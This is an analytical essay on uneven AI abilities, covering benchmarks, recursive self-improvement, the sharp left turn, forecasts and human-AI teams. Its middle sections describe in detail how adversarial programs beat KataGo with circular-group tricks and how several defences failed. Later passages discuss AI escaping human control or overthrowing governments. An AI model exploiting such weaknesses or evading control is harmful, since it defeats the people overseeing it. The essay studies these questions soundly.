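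Further progress makes that lead more even when it is measured in metres, but not when it is measured as a ratio. After the first doubling, the model is ahead of people by 4 metres on the short spans and 1 metre on the long ones. After a second doubling, it is ahead by 4.5 and 3 metres. People's spans go from 5 and 1.25 times as long as the model's to 10 and 2.5 times as long, so the first ratio is still four times the second.

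Developers can also aim at known gaps, which Gans's result about scaling leaves out. He treats this separately, under the name "regularity", and includes collecting data for neglected subjects and extra training on common failures. He proves that one new pylon helps the walker most in the middle of the longest span, and that the benefit grows with the square of that span's length. Applied to a 10-metre stretch of the bridge, his formulas give:

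| New pylons | Spans (metres) | Engineer's average | Walker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| One in the middle of each span | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One in the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One in the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Adding one pylon to the long span helps the walker almost as much as adding two spread evenly, and it cuts the ratio of the longest span to the shortest from four to two. Adding one to the short span barely helps the walker, but it improves the engineer's average exactly as much as adding one to the long span. A developer who wants a better average on this kind of benchmark therefore has no reason to prefer the long span.

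Longer reasoning can also reduce relative unevenness. Gans treats it as a second, noisy estimate of the answer. If the original error is v and the second estimate's error is e, combining them gives an error of v × e / (v + e). When e is 1, errors of 2 and 0.5 fall to about 0.67 and 0.33, so the larger error goes from four times the smaller to twice. This assumes that the second estimate is equally good in every area. That doesn't seem to be true for vision, since longer reasoning barely improved scores on the questions with pictures in Humanity's First Exam.

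The model also assumes that knowledge is equally dense everywhere, though Gans notes that less dense regions would stay hard even for a very large model. It further assumes that new knowledge never makes an answer worse, whereas in practice training on one task can damage performance on another. Targeting gaps also requires someone to find them first.

### Longer tasks and more ideas

Data on long software tasks show something like Gans's scaling result. Mineault and colleagues compared models' time horizons at 80% success with those at 50%. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon stayed at about 0.2. The 80% horizon must therefore have grown in proportion, from under a minute to about three hours. Models can now complete much longer tasks, but the relative gap between what they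 can sometimes do and what they can usually do has not narrowed.

Mineault and colleagues interpret the ratio as a sign of how well a system recovers from mistakes. It would be about 0.32 for a system with a constant failure rate, and it is 0.04 for people, who can notice an error and change course. They conclude that models recover better than they did before GPT-4 but have not moved closer to people since. This inference is shaky because the ratio would also fall below 0.32 if some tasks were much harder for the system than others of the same length, even if it never corrected a mistake. In that case, the ratio would partly measure how uneven the system's abilities are.

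Other data seem to show unevenness growing. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues gave 30 versions of 19 language models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model had to keep proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Weak models produced few ideas on every question. Stronger models produced many more on some questions but still very few on others, so the range across questions widened as the average number of ideas rose.

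The strongest models in that comparison, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, were already old when the results appeared. Whether progress seems to increase unevenness also depends partly on whether researchers count successes or failures. The number of ideas has no upper limit, so better models have more room to differ from one question to the next, while errors can only shrink towards zero.

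### How quickly models closed the ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly a large weakness can disappear. The 3% score below comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025), and the scores of under 1% come from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). The November scores come from two articles by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

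| Test | Earlier score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | No earlier score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, people could solve all of its games and outperformed the models. Within eight months, it was clear that this advantage was not permanent.

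This is a much bigger change in relative performance than Gans's scaling result would suggest. Models were already excellent at many other tasks in March, so they can't have improved nearly as much on those. It is more likely that developers targeted a known gap, because the ARC tests are famous and developers compete on them. Better general reasoning and memory may also have contributed.

### Superhuman Go programs and circular groups

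Go programs have a weakness that has lasted longer. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The best programs have been far stronger than people since the late 2010s, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that one of the strongest, KataGo, loses to a simple trick.

The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to build a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones formed a ring, which the attacker then surrounded from outside. KataGo had many chances to save its stones but did not respond to the danger until it was too late. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

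The trick also worked against other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned to use it without a computer's help and beat several of these programs. The attacker could still win when KataGo searched for longer, examining ten million positions before each move.

In 2024 Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers were already using one of them, starting a small share of its practice games from positions with circular groups. With this training, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with 8% of the computing used for the defence, and it won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the same trick. Another attacker used a new trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rules then prevented it from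 taking one back. This attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo did a moderate amount of search.

For their next defence, they spent nine rounds training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, also learned to use circular groups and won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at a moderate level of search.

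The last defence Tseng and colleagues tested was a different type of network. KataGo's network processed the board in small neighbourhoods, which might have made it hard to recognise that a group forms a ring. The researchers trained a Go program of professional strength that used a vision transformer instead, but it also lost to circular attacks. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself never faces an opponent with a different style of play, so it may never explore positions of this kind.

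David Wu, who created KataGo, said in a March 2026 interview (Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*) that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of them. But he called the underlying problem unsolved. Circular groups can combine with other features of a position in so many ways that some combination will still fool the program. People can usually grasp the idea once someone explains it, whereas a network seems to need examples of almost every variation.

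Wu blames both thin data and poor generalisation. Rings are rare in practice games, so the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. It uses one such rule to judge whether an enclosed empty point, called an eye, will protect a group from capture. The rule depends on who holds the four corners around the point, and it can be wrong when the group loops back on itself. Beginners make the same mistake but can learn to avoid it without thousands of examples.

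Around August 2026, after that interview, KataGo's developers released a transformer network. The Go analysis service AI Sensei described it as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The announcement does not cover circular groups, and using a transformer did not protect the program that Tseng and colleagues trained.

KataGo also lost a match in July 2026, but for a different reason. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report. Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. That game was mainly a contest for territory, without a fierce fight in the middle. The match result suggests that KataGo is about two stones stronger than the best human player under those conditions, but it doesn't show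 whether the circular weakness remains.

### Does closing a benchmark close the weakness?

The Go defences show that a system can score perfectly on a test and still have the weakness the test was meant to reveal. If the original attacker had been the benchmark, KataGo's score would have risen from about 3% to 100%, and the problem would have looked solved. Only testing against a new attacker showed that the fix was narrow, as we would expect from Mitchell's claim about generalisation.

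The ARC tests are closer to the original attacker than to a new one, because their designers fix the puzzles or games in advance. Keeping them secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. Comparing results across the series provides a partial check. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on ARC-AGI-1, which uses static puzzles, yet leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it was released. Doing well on the puzzles had not enabled models to work out an unfamiliar game.

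On the other hand, models went from under 1% to over 70% on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months, while going from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 took 18 months. If success on one test didn't help with others, there would be no particular reason for progress on a new and different test to be so fast. Something may have carried over, though developers in 2026 also had more computing power, better methods and plenty of motivation. A stronger test would be a new set of games, built on different principles, that models attempted before any developer had trained models on similar games.

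The Go attacks are a harsher test than any of these because an attacker can play a frozen program millions of times and keep whatever works, which nobody can do to a person. People have exploitable weaknesses too, as optical illusions and confidence tricks show. Tseng and colleagues therefore include a milder standard, which requires only that a program avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make. The versions of KataGo they tested failed even that standard. Amateurs were better than KataGo at defending a ring of stones, so if we divide Go into tasks that small, KataGo was better than people at some of them but not at all of them.

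Weaknesses that nobody tests are likely to last longest. Mineault and colleagues found that the benchmark results developers published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 rarely covered abilities such as monitoring one's own thinking or understanding other people's feelings. Developers work on the weaknesses they can measure, so a model's published scores may even out faster than its abilities do.

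## Could an advanced AI system remove its own remaining weaknesses?

Until now, people have chosen which weaknesses in AI models to fix, and have tended to overlook the ones that no benchmark measures. An AI system that was good enough at AI research could itself look for tasks at which people still beat it, work out why, and design the training or extra parts it needed. Every remaining human advantage might then be temporary.

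Bostrom makes a version of this argument in his 2014 book. He lists six "superpowers" that an AI system might have, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. Another is intelligence amplification, the ability to make itself and other AI systems more intelligent. A system with only this skill could use it to acquire the others. If it was bad at persuading people, for example, it could do the research needed to become good at it.

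The full argument for eventual dominance needs four premises:

1. AI will become better than people at AI research.
2. That research can raise any ability a machine can have above the human level.
3. Machines can have every ability that people have.
4. Someone, or some AI system, will direct enough research at every gap.

If all four premises are true, AI will eventually surpass people at everything except tasks such as tic-tac-toe, which people can already do perfectly. Without the last premise, the argument shows only that AI could surpass people at all these other tasks, not that it will.

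Bostrom describes the speed of self-improvement with a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort put into the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each improvement takes. Suppose AI does nearly all the design work, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

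The equation treats intelligence as one quantity, so it can't show whether a system's weaknesses would disappear, but we can apply it to one ability at a time. The invented system with the partial lead, for example, scores 45 at negotiating against 60 for people. If each extra point takes 5 units of research effort, catching up takes 75 units. At 20 units a year, the system catches up in less than four years, and at 2 units a year, it needs more than 37. If nobody spends any effort on negotiating, it never catches up. If the effort starts at 2 units and doubles every year, the total reaches 62 units after five years and 126 after six, so the system catches up during the sixth year.

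### Has AI made AI research faster?

The evidence on whether AI is becoming good at AI research is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

AI can do much of a lab's programming and still rely on people. According to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet around 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

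We can't tell from that 88% how much time people saved. Suppose all changes used to take the same amount of human time. If 12% of them now take none and the rest take as long as before, people get through the work about 1.14 times as fast (1/0.88). If the rest instead take half as long, people get through it about 2.3 times as fast. These speedups apply only to programming, which is one part of research.

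On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent progress. This seems to contradict the October report, but the company had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks before he spoke, and AI's contribution may have grown by then. The October finding is still better evidence because it came from a formal assessment, whereas The News International reports no measurement behind his remark. More computing could also explain the progress. Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab credited Argon's unusually high score on its internal capability index to more computing and organisational investment.

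AI may have helped more at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this figure that programming agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's total output. The estimate assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because AI makes long programs easy to produce. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

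In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public records of discoveries and found clear changes in the pace of mathematics and of finding software vulnerabilities, but none in the pace of improvements to algorithms. Two of the records, nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, come from contests to train small neural networks as fast as possible. Neither showed a clear acceleration, although language models had contributed to both. METR finds this puzzling, because in January another group had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. Public contests may miss much of what the large companies do in private.

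None of this shows that AI is already better than people at AI research, though it may soon be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about this in autumn 2026, after watching AI's progress on problems with checkable answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Much of AI research is checkable, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the error rate. But they also have to decide what to try and which abilities to test, and METR's staff found the models' designs for new tests useless. An AI system may therefore have to improve its judgement before it can reliably find and fix its other weaknesses.

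### Experiments, scarce data and time

Even an excellent researcher sometimes has to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and six months of growing cells in a laboratory. An AI system that thinks 100 times as fast would cut the thinking to about two days, but the project would still take just over six months, about half the original time. Progress may then be limited more by testing ideas than by coming up with them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation a new bottleneck in science.

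The same problem affects abilities that depend on results in the physical world. A robot learning to handle fragile objects has to break some, unless its developers have a very good simulation. A system that gives advice on raising children may have to wait twenty years to learn how well it worked. Other data, such as the unwritten habits of a particular office, are scarce because they exist in few places.

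These limits apply to people too. Parents can't know how a child will turn out until the child grows up, and new employees have to learn the habits of the office. A machine needs only slightly better results to overtake people, so it doesn't necessarily need more evidence than they have. But it needs to learn from that evidence about as efficiently as they do, and Sutskever and Mitchell deny that current models can.

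Machines can partly make up for slow learning by pooling their experience. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of self-driving vehicles. If a thousand robots each practise for one day and share what they learn, they have collected almost three years of practice. Pooling does not speed up a process that is itself slow, such as a child growing up.

Together, these replies suggest that research can close most gaps, but at very different speeds. None of them identifies an ability that research could never improve. Even so, several years of targeted training had not fully removed KataGo's weakness with circular groups.

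The gaps that take longest to close may also give people little protection. A system trained entirely inside a data centre might be hopeless at fixing a leaking pipe. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that such a system could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

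### Is there anything a machine cannot have?

People's abilities come from their brains and bodies, which are physical systems. If one physical system can negotiate or comfort a friend, it is hard to see why people could never build another that does so at least as well. This is a good reason to believe that machines can in principle have every human ability. It is a weaker reason to expect today's kind of computer to have them all, since an ability might depend on hardware or a body that nobody has yet designed.

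Some tasks require a human by definition. A widower in a bereavement group can tell a new member how he got through his first year alone. A machine could give the same advice, and perhaps put it better, but however intelligent it is, it could not share its own experience of losing a wife. A prediction that AI will surpass people in every way is false unless it excludes such tasks.

### Effort goes where it pays

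Companies fix weaknesses that lose them customers or embarrass them. Miscounting coffee mugs may now be one of these, because the mistake has become famous, but thousands of other small weaknesses are not. People have left similar gaps in their own technology. They still use dogs to sniff out explosives and drugs, partly because trained dogs are good enough that replacing them has never been urgent.

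If AI makes research much cheaper, more of these gaps become worth closing. A company won't pay a million dollars to fix a fault that costs it a thousand, but it may pay a hundred. Cheap research could remove many unimportant weaknesses. But computing power would still be limited, and a computer working on an unimportant gap can't be used for something more valuable.

An AI system that directed its own research would face the same choice. It would have reason to improve the abilities that served its aims, but no obvious reason to master others, such as folk dancing. The assumption that someone will direct enough research at every gap is therefore the weakest part of the argument, if those gaps include trivial ones. The assumption is much more plausible for abilities that matter commercially or strategically.

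### Soares's sharp left turn

If an AI system's abilities developed together, nobody would have to target each weakness separately. In *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that they largely do. He predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities begin to work well far outside the conditions of its training. He expects such a system to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats.

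Soares's reason is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the same rules of arithmetic apply to any bag of apples. He compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", which a system slides into once training has pushed it far enough. His main example is human evolution, since people reached the Moon even though natural selection did not breed them for rocket engineering. He says self-improvement is only one way the sharp left turn could happen, because people overtook the other animals without redesigning their own brains.

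Soares also argues that a system's alignment would fail to generalise along with its capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. The dispute is about what a system would aim at, not whether its abilities would improve together.

The human example is better evidence for improvement across many skills than for improvement in every skill. People are better than chimpanzees at an enormous variety of skills, as Soares says, but chimpanzees are still better at climbing trees. A common core of good reasoning would presumably help most with tasks that depend on reasoning. On Humanity's First Exam, the Google researchers' test of easy questions, longer reasoning helped far more with mathematics than with pictures.

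Another difficulty is that two abilities can rest on the same principles and still arrive decades apart. In a comment under Soares's post, a reader points out that people have learned to harness enormous amounts of energy but can't produce useful amounts of matter from it, even though matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level. The reader was asking whether an AI system that learned science would learn to pursue goals coherently at about the same time, but the point applies to abilities in general.

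### Building or calling a tool

People cannot fly unaided, but Soares notes that machines let them surpass other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. An AI system could likewise surpass people at a task that it cannot do well itself by building or using a tool. For example, a language model that is poor at long multiplication can use a calculator. Bostrom uses the term "indirect reach" for what a system can achieve by first creating something else.

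This route to dominance is easier, and it changes what we should compare with people. Morris and colleagues distinguish the model layer, which is the model alone, from the system layer, which includes its tools and user interface. Their jaggedness index compares a model alone with people who have no tools. They describe this as a simplification because both will usually have tools. A system can outperform people on a task even when the model inside it would do worse than they do.

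A model gains little from a tool that would correct a weakness if it doesn't recognise when to use it. Suppose the invented system that scores 45 at negotiating can call a specialised program that scores 80. If it calls the program for 90% of negotiations, it averages 76.5, which is better than people's score of 60. If it calls the program for only 40%, it averages 59, which is still worse. It needs to call the program about 43% of the time to match people.

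There also has to be a limit on what counts as a tool. If the system could email a human negotiator and forward the reply, it would negotiate at least as well as people do, but nobody would say that AI had surpassed them. And if the system can use tools, people should be able to use theirs too for the comparison to be fair.

### Drexler's many services

Drexler takes the idea of a system built from parts much further. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI consists of many systems that each provide a service, such as translating a language or designing a machine part. Some of these services carry out AI research, and one develops new services. When people need an ability that no existing service provides, they have a new service built. Drexler rejects the assumption that superintelligence would be a single mind that improves itself.

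In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in this name serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He avoided "general" because people who say AGI usually mean an agent, a system that pursues goals. In his model, agents are products that the technology can supply, not what drives its progress.

This makes self-improvement something a whole industry does. Translation software can get better without rewriting itself, because other systems can design its replacement. Drexler considers automating research in this way the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and thinks self-rewriting AI agents have no natural role in it.

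Drexler's model therefore supports the idea that AI as a whole could surpass people at nearly everything, but gives no reason to expect any one system to do so. He calls the services "asymptotically" comprehensive, meaning that they get ever closer to covering every task without necessarily covering them all. At any given time, some services would not exist yet, often because nobody had asked for them.

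The AI systems of 2026 partly fit both pictures. A leading language model does many jobs that Drexler might have assigned to separate services, but it also calls search engines and other programs, and companies run models in teams. Combining specialised services also takes work. If a job needs ten services and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time, unless something catches the errors.

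### What are the forecasters forecasting?

Forecasts of when AI will overtake people differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. Patel expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discuss whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Christiano estimates the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows progress.

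In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years of November 2026 |
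| Patel | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
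| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2116 |

Patel's forecast could come true without AI surpassing people at everything, because it requires AI only to match the best experts, and many human abilities do not belong to any field of expertise. Erdil's two forecasts are compatible for a similar reason, since AI that beats every expert could still leave some jobs to people for years. Patel does not think current models can automate all office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says they are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. His forecast depends on automated research removing that weakness.

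The two survey dates are harder to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. This gap is much larger than the gap between most rival forecasters, and it comes largely from the wording of the questions. People asked about tasks may think of separate pieces of work, while people asked about occupations may imagine replacing a whole surgeon or teacher.

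Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, so their definition leaves out tasks like the widower's. Their respondents also answered before most of the progress of 2024–2026. Between the 2022 survey and this one, the median forecast for when AI could do every task had already moved from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for every occupation from 2164 to 2116.

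Some of the individual forecasts can be tested much sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

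## When do people still add something to a more capable AI?

Even if AI becomes better than people at every task, people may still contribute in two ways. A person who does some of the work gives the AI more time for the rest, and a person may be right in cases where the AI is wrong. These benefits are easy to confuse, but either can exist without the other.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose an office has one AI system and one employee, and both work eight hours a day. In an hour, the AI can fix 20 software faults or write 10 letters, while the employee can fix one fault or write five letters. The office has to send 40 letters a day and wants to fix as many faults as it can.

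| Division of work | Letters | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does both jobs and the employee does nothing | 40 | 80 |
| The AI does both jobs and the employee fixes faults | 40 | 88 |
| The employee writes letters and the AI fixes faults | 40 | 160 |

The AI is better at both jobs, yet the office fixes twice as many faults when the employee writes the letters. The AI could fix two faults in the time it takes to write a letter, while the employee could fix only a fifth of a fault in the time he takes to write one, so economists say that he has a comparative advantage at letters. David Ricardo made this argument about trade in 1817, showing that Portugal could gain by buying cloth from England even if Portugal needed less labour to make it.

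Dividing the work this way helps only because the AI's lead is larger in one task than in the other. The AI is 20 times as fast as the employee at fixing faults but only twice as fast at writing letters. If it were ten times as fast at both, it wouldn't matter who did which job, though the employee would still add a little output by working.

The argument also requires the AI's time to be scarce. If the office can run a second copy of the AI for $1 an hour, that copy will write the 40 letters in four hours for $4. The office then has no reason to pay the employee more than $4 for the day, or 50 cents an hour. But if no second copy is available and each repair is worth $50, the employee frees the AI to do an extra $4,000 of repairs a day, and the office could pay him very well.

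The employee's help must also save the AI more time than it takes up. If the AI can write a letter in six minutes but needs six minutes to brief the employee on each letter and check the result, he saves it no time.

Comparative advantage therefore means that people can add to output under certain conditions, but it doesn't guarantee them a good living or any influence. Horses could still pull loads after tractors arrived, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. The employee can double the number of repairs and still have no say in what the office does.

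### Complementary errors

Now suppose the office wants correct answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a contract is valid. The AI is right 95% of the time and the employee 80%, and their errors are independent, so the employee is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Employee right | Employee wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76% | 19% |
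| AI wrong | 4% | 1% |

Somebody who always knew whether to trust the AI or the employee would be right 99% of the time, and wrong only when both were wrong. Always trusting the AI gives 95%. Tossing a coin whenever the two disagree gives 87.5%, the average of the AI's 95% and the employee's 80%. Combining the answers badly is therefore much worse than ignoring the employee.

The two disagree on 23 of every 100 questions, and the AI is right on 19 of those. To do better than the AI alone, whoever settles the disagreements must choose correctly more than 83% of the time. If the employee decides and catches three-quarters of the AI errors he could correct, he adds 3 percentage points. But if he also overrules the AI in a fifth of the cases where it is right and he is wrong, he loses 3.8 points, and the team ends up at 94.2%, which is 0.8 points below the AI alone.

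*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general rule for when people improve on a more accurate AI. If people keep every answer that they and the AI agree on, the team beats the AI alone exactly when people's overrides are right more often than wrong.

The possible gain shrinks if the errors tend to coincide. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the chance that both are wrong as:

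e₁ × e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 5% and 20%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the chance that both are wrong from 1% to 2.7%, so even a perfect judge would be right only 97.3% of the time. At a correlation of about 0.46, the employee is wrong whenever the AI is, so nobody can improve on the AI by consulting him.

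People and AI systems can make the same mistakes because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, both may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. A less accurate adviser who makes different mistakes from the AI can be more useful than a better one who makes the same mistakes, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes about combining forecasts. In this office, an adviser who was right 94% of the time but got every question wrong that the AI got wrong would add nothing, while the employee could add up to four points.

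These gains are possible even if the AI has dominance, because dominance compares average performance on each task. An AI that is better on average than every radiologist at reading scans can still misread a scan that some radiologist would read correctly.

### Dividing the work in advance

If the AI is better at only some kinds of questions, people can improve the results without judging each answer. Suppose the AI's 95% average consists of 99% on text questions, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 59% on picture questions. The employee gets 80% of both right. If he takes all the picture questions, the office's accuracy rises to 97.1%. But if the AI scores 96% on text and 85% on pictures, giving him all the questions of either kind would lower the office's accuracy. He can then improve the results only by spotting the AI's individual mistakes.

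The rule also requires the office to know that pictures are the AI's weak point. Prunty and colleagues argue that organisations can make better use of a less capable system that fails predictably than of a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. If people can predict the failures, they can check only the risky cases; otherwise they have to check everything or accept the risk.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, popularized the phrase "jagged frontier" and showed this problem in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. When tasks suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of them and worked 25.1% faster, according to the summary by Margondai and colleagues. On a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage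 points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

The frontier in the title is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides. The experiment compared consultants with and without AI, so it shows that AI can help or mislead people, but not whether the consultants who had AI did better than GPT-4 would have done alone.

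### Do teams beat the better partner?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured all three: people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older than today's language models. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models, with almost no overlap in the studies. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations:

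| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than the better partner did alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.35 means that about 64% of the better partner's results are higher than the average team result.

This benchmark is slightly unfair to teams. The higher of two measured scores tends to be the one that benefited from luck, so a team exactly as good as both its members would appear to lose. That bias should be largest when the partners are close in ability. In the 2024 analysis, however, the result depended on who was stronger. According to Margondai and colleagues, teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when people were better than the AI and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Scaffolding Human-AI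 Collaboration* (2026) notes that creating content was an exception to the general pattern of losses.

The 2026 analysis covers 420 papers, but only 171 of its 1,955 measurements compare teams with the better partner working alone, because few experiments tested AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the advantage of dividing work in advance, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

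### Doctors who overrule the AI

Campagner and colleagues examined seven studies in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and made a final decision. The last two columns count the cases in which doctors disagreed with the AI and kept their own diagnosis.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right | Overrides that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
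| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

In the four studies where the AI was ahead, the team did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, doctors were slightly ahead, and the team did better than either the doctors or the AI alone.

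Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their counts, doctors overrode the AI too often in the four studies where it was ahead. They kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, although the AI was right in more than half of them. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI advice, so the results are better evidence of how doctors treat advice than of what current systems can do.

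Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested doctors with a real language model. Forty-six doctors who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer of an AI adviser called CORA, with passages from its medical sources, and could change their minds. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model from Meta. The published counts allow the same comparison as in the invented office:

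| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% |
| A coin toss between doctor and CORA | 79.1% |
| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 87.5% |
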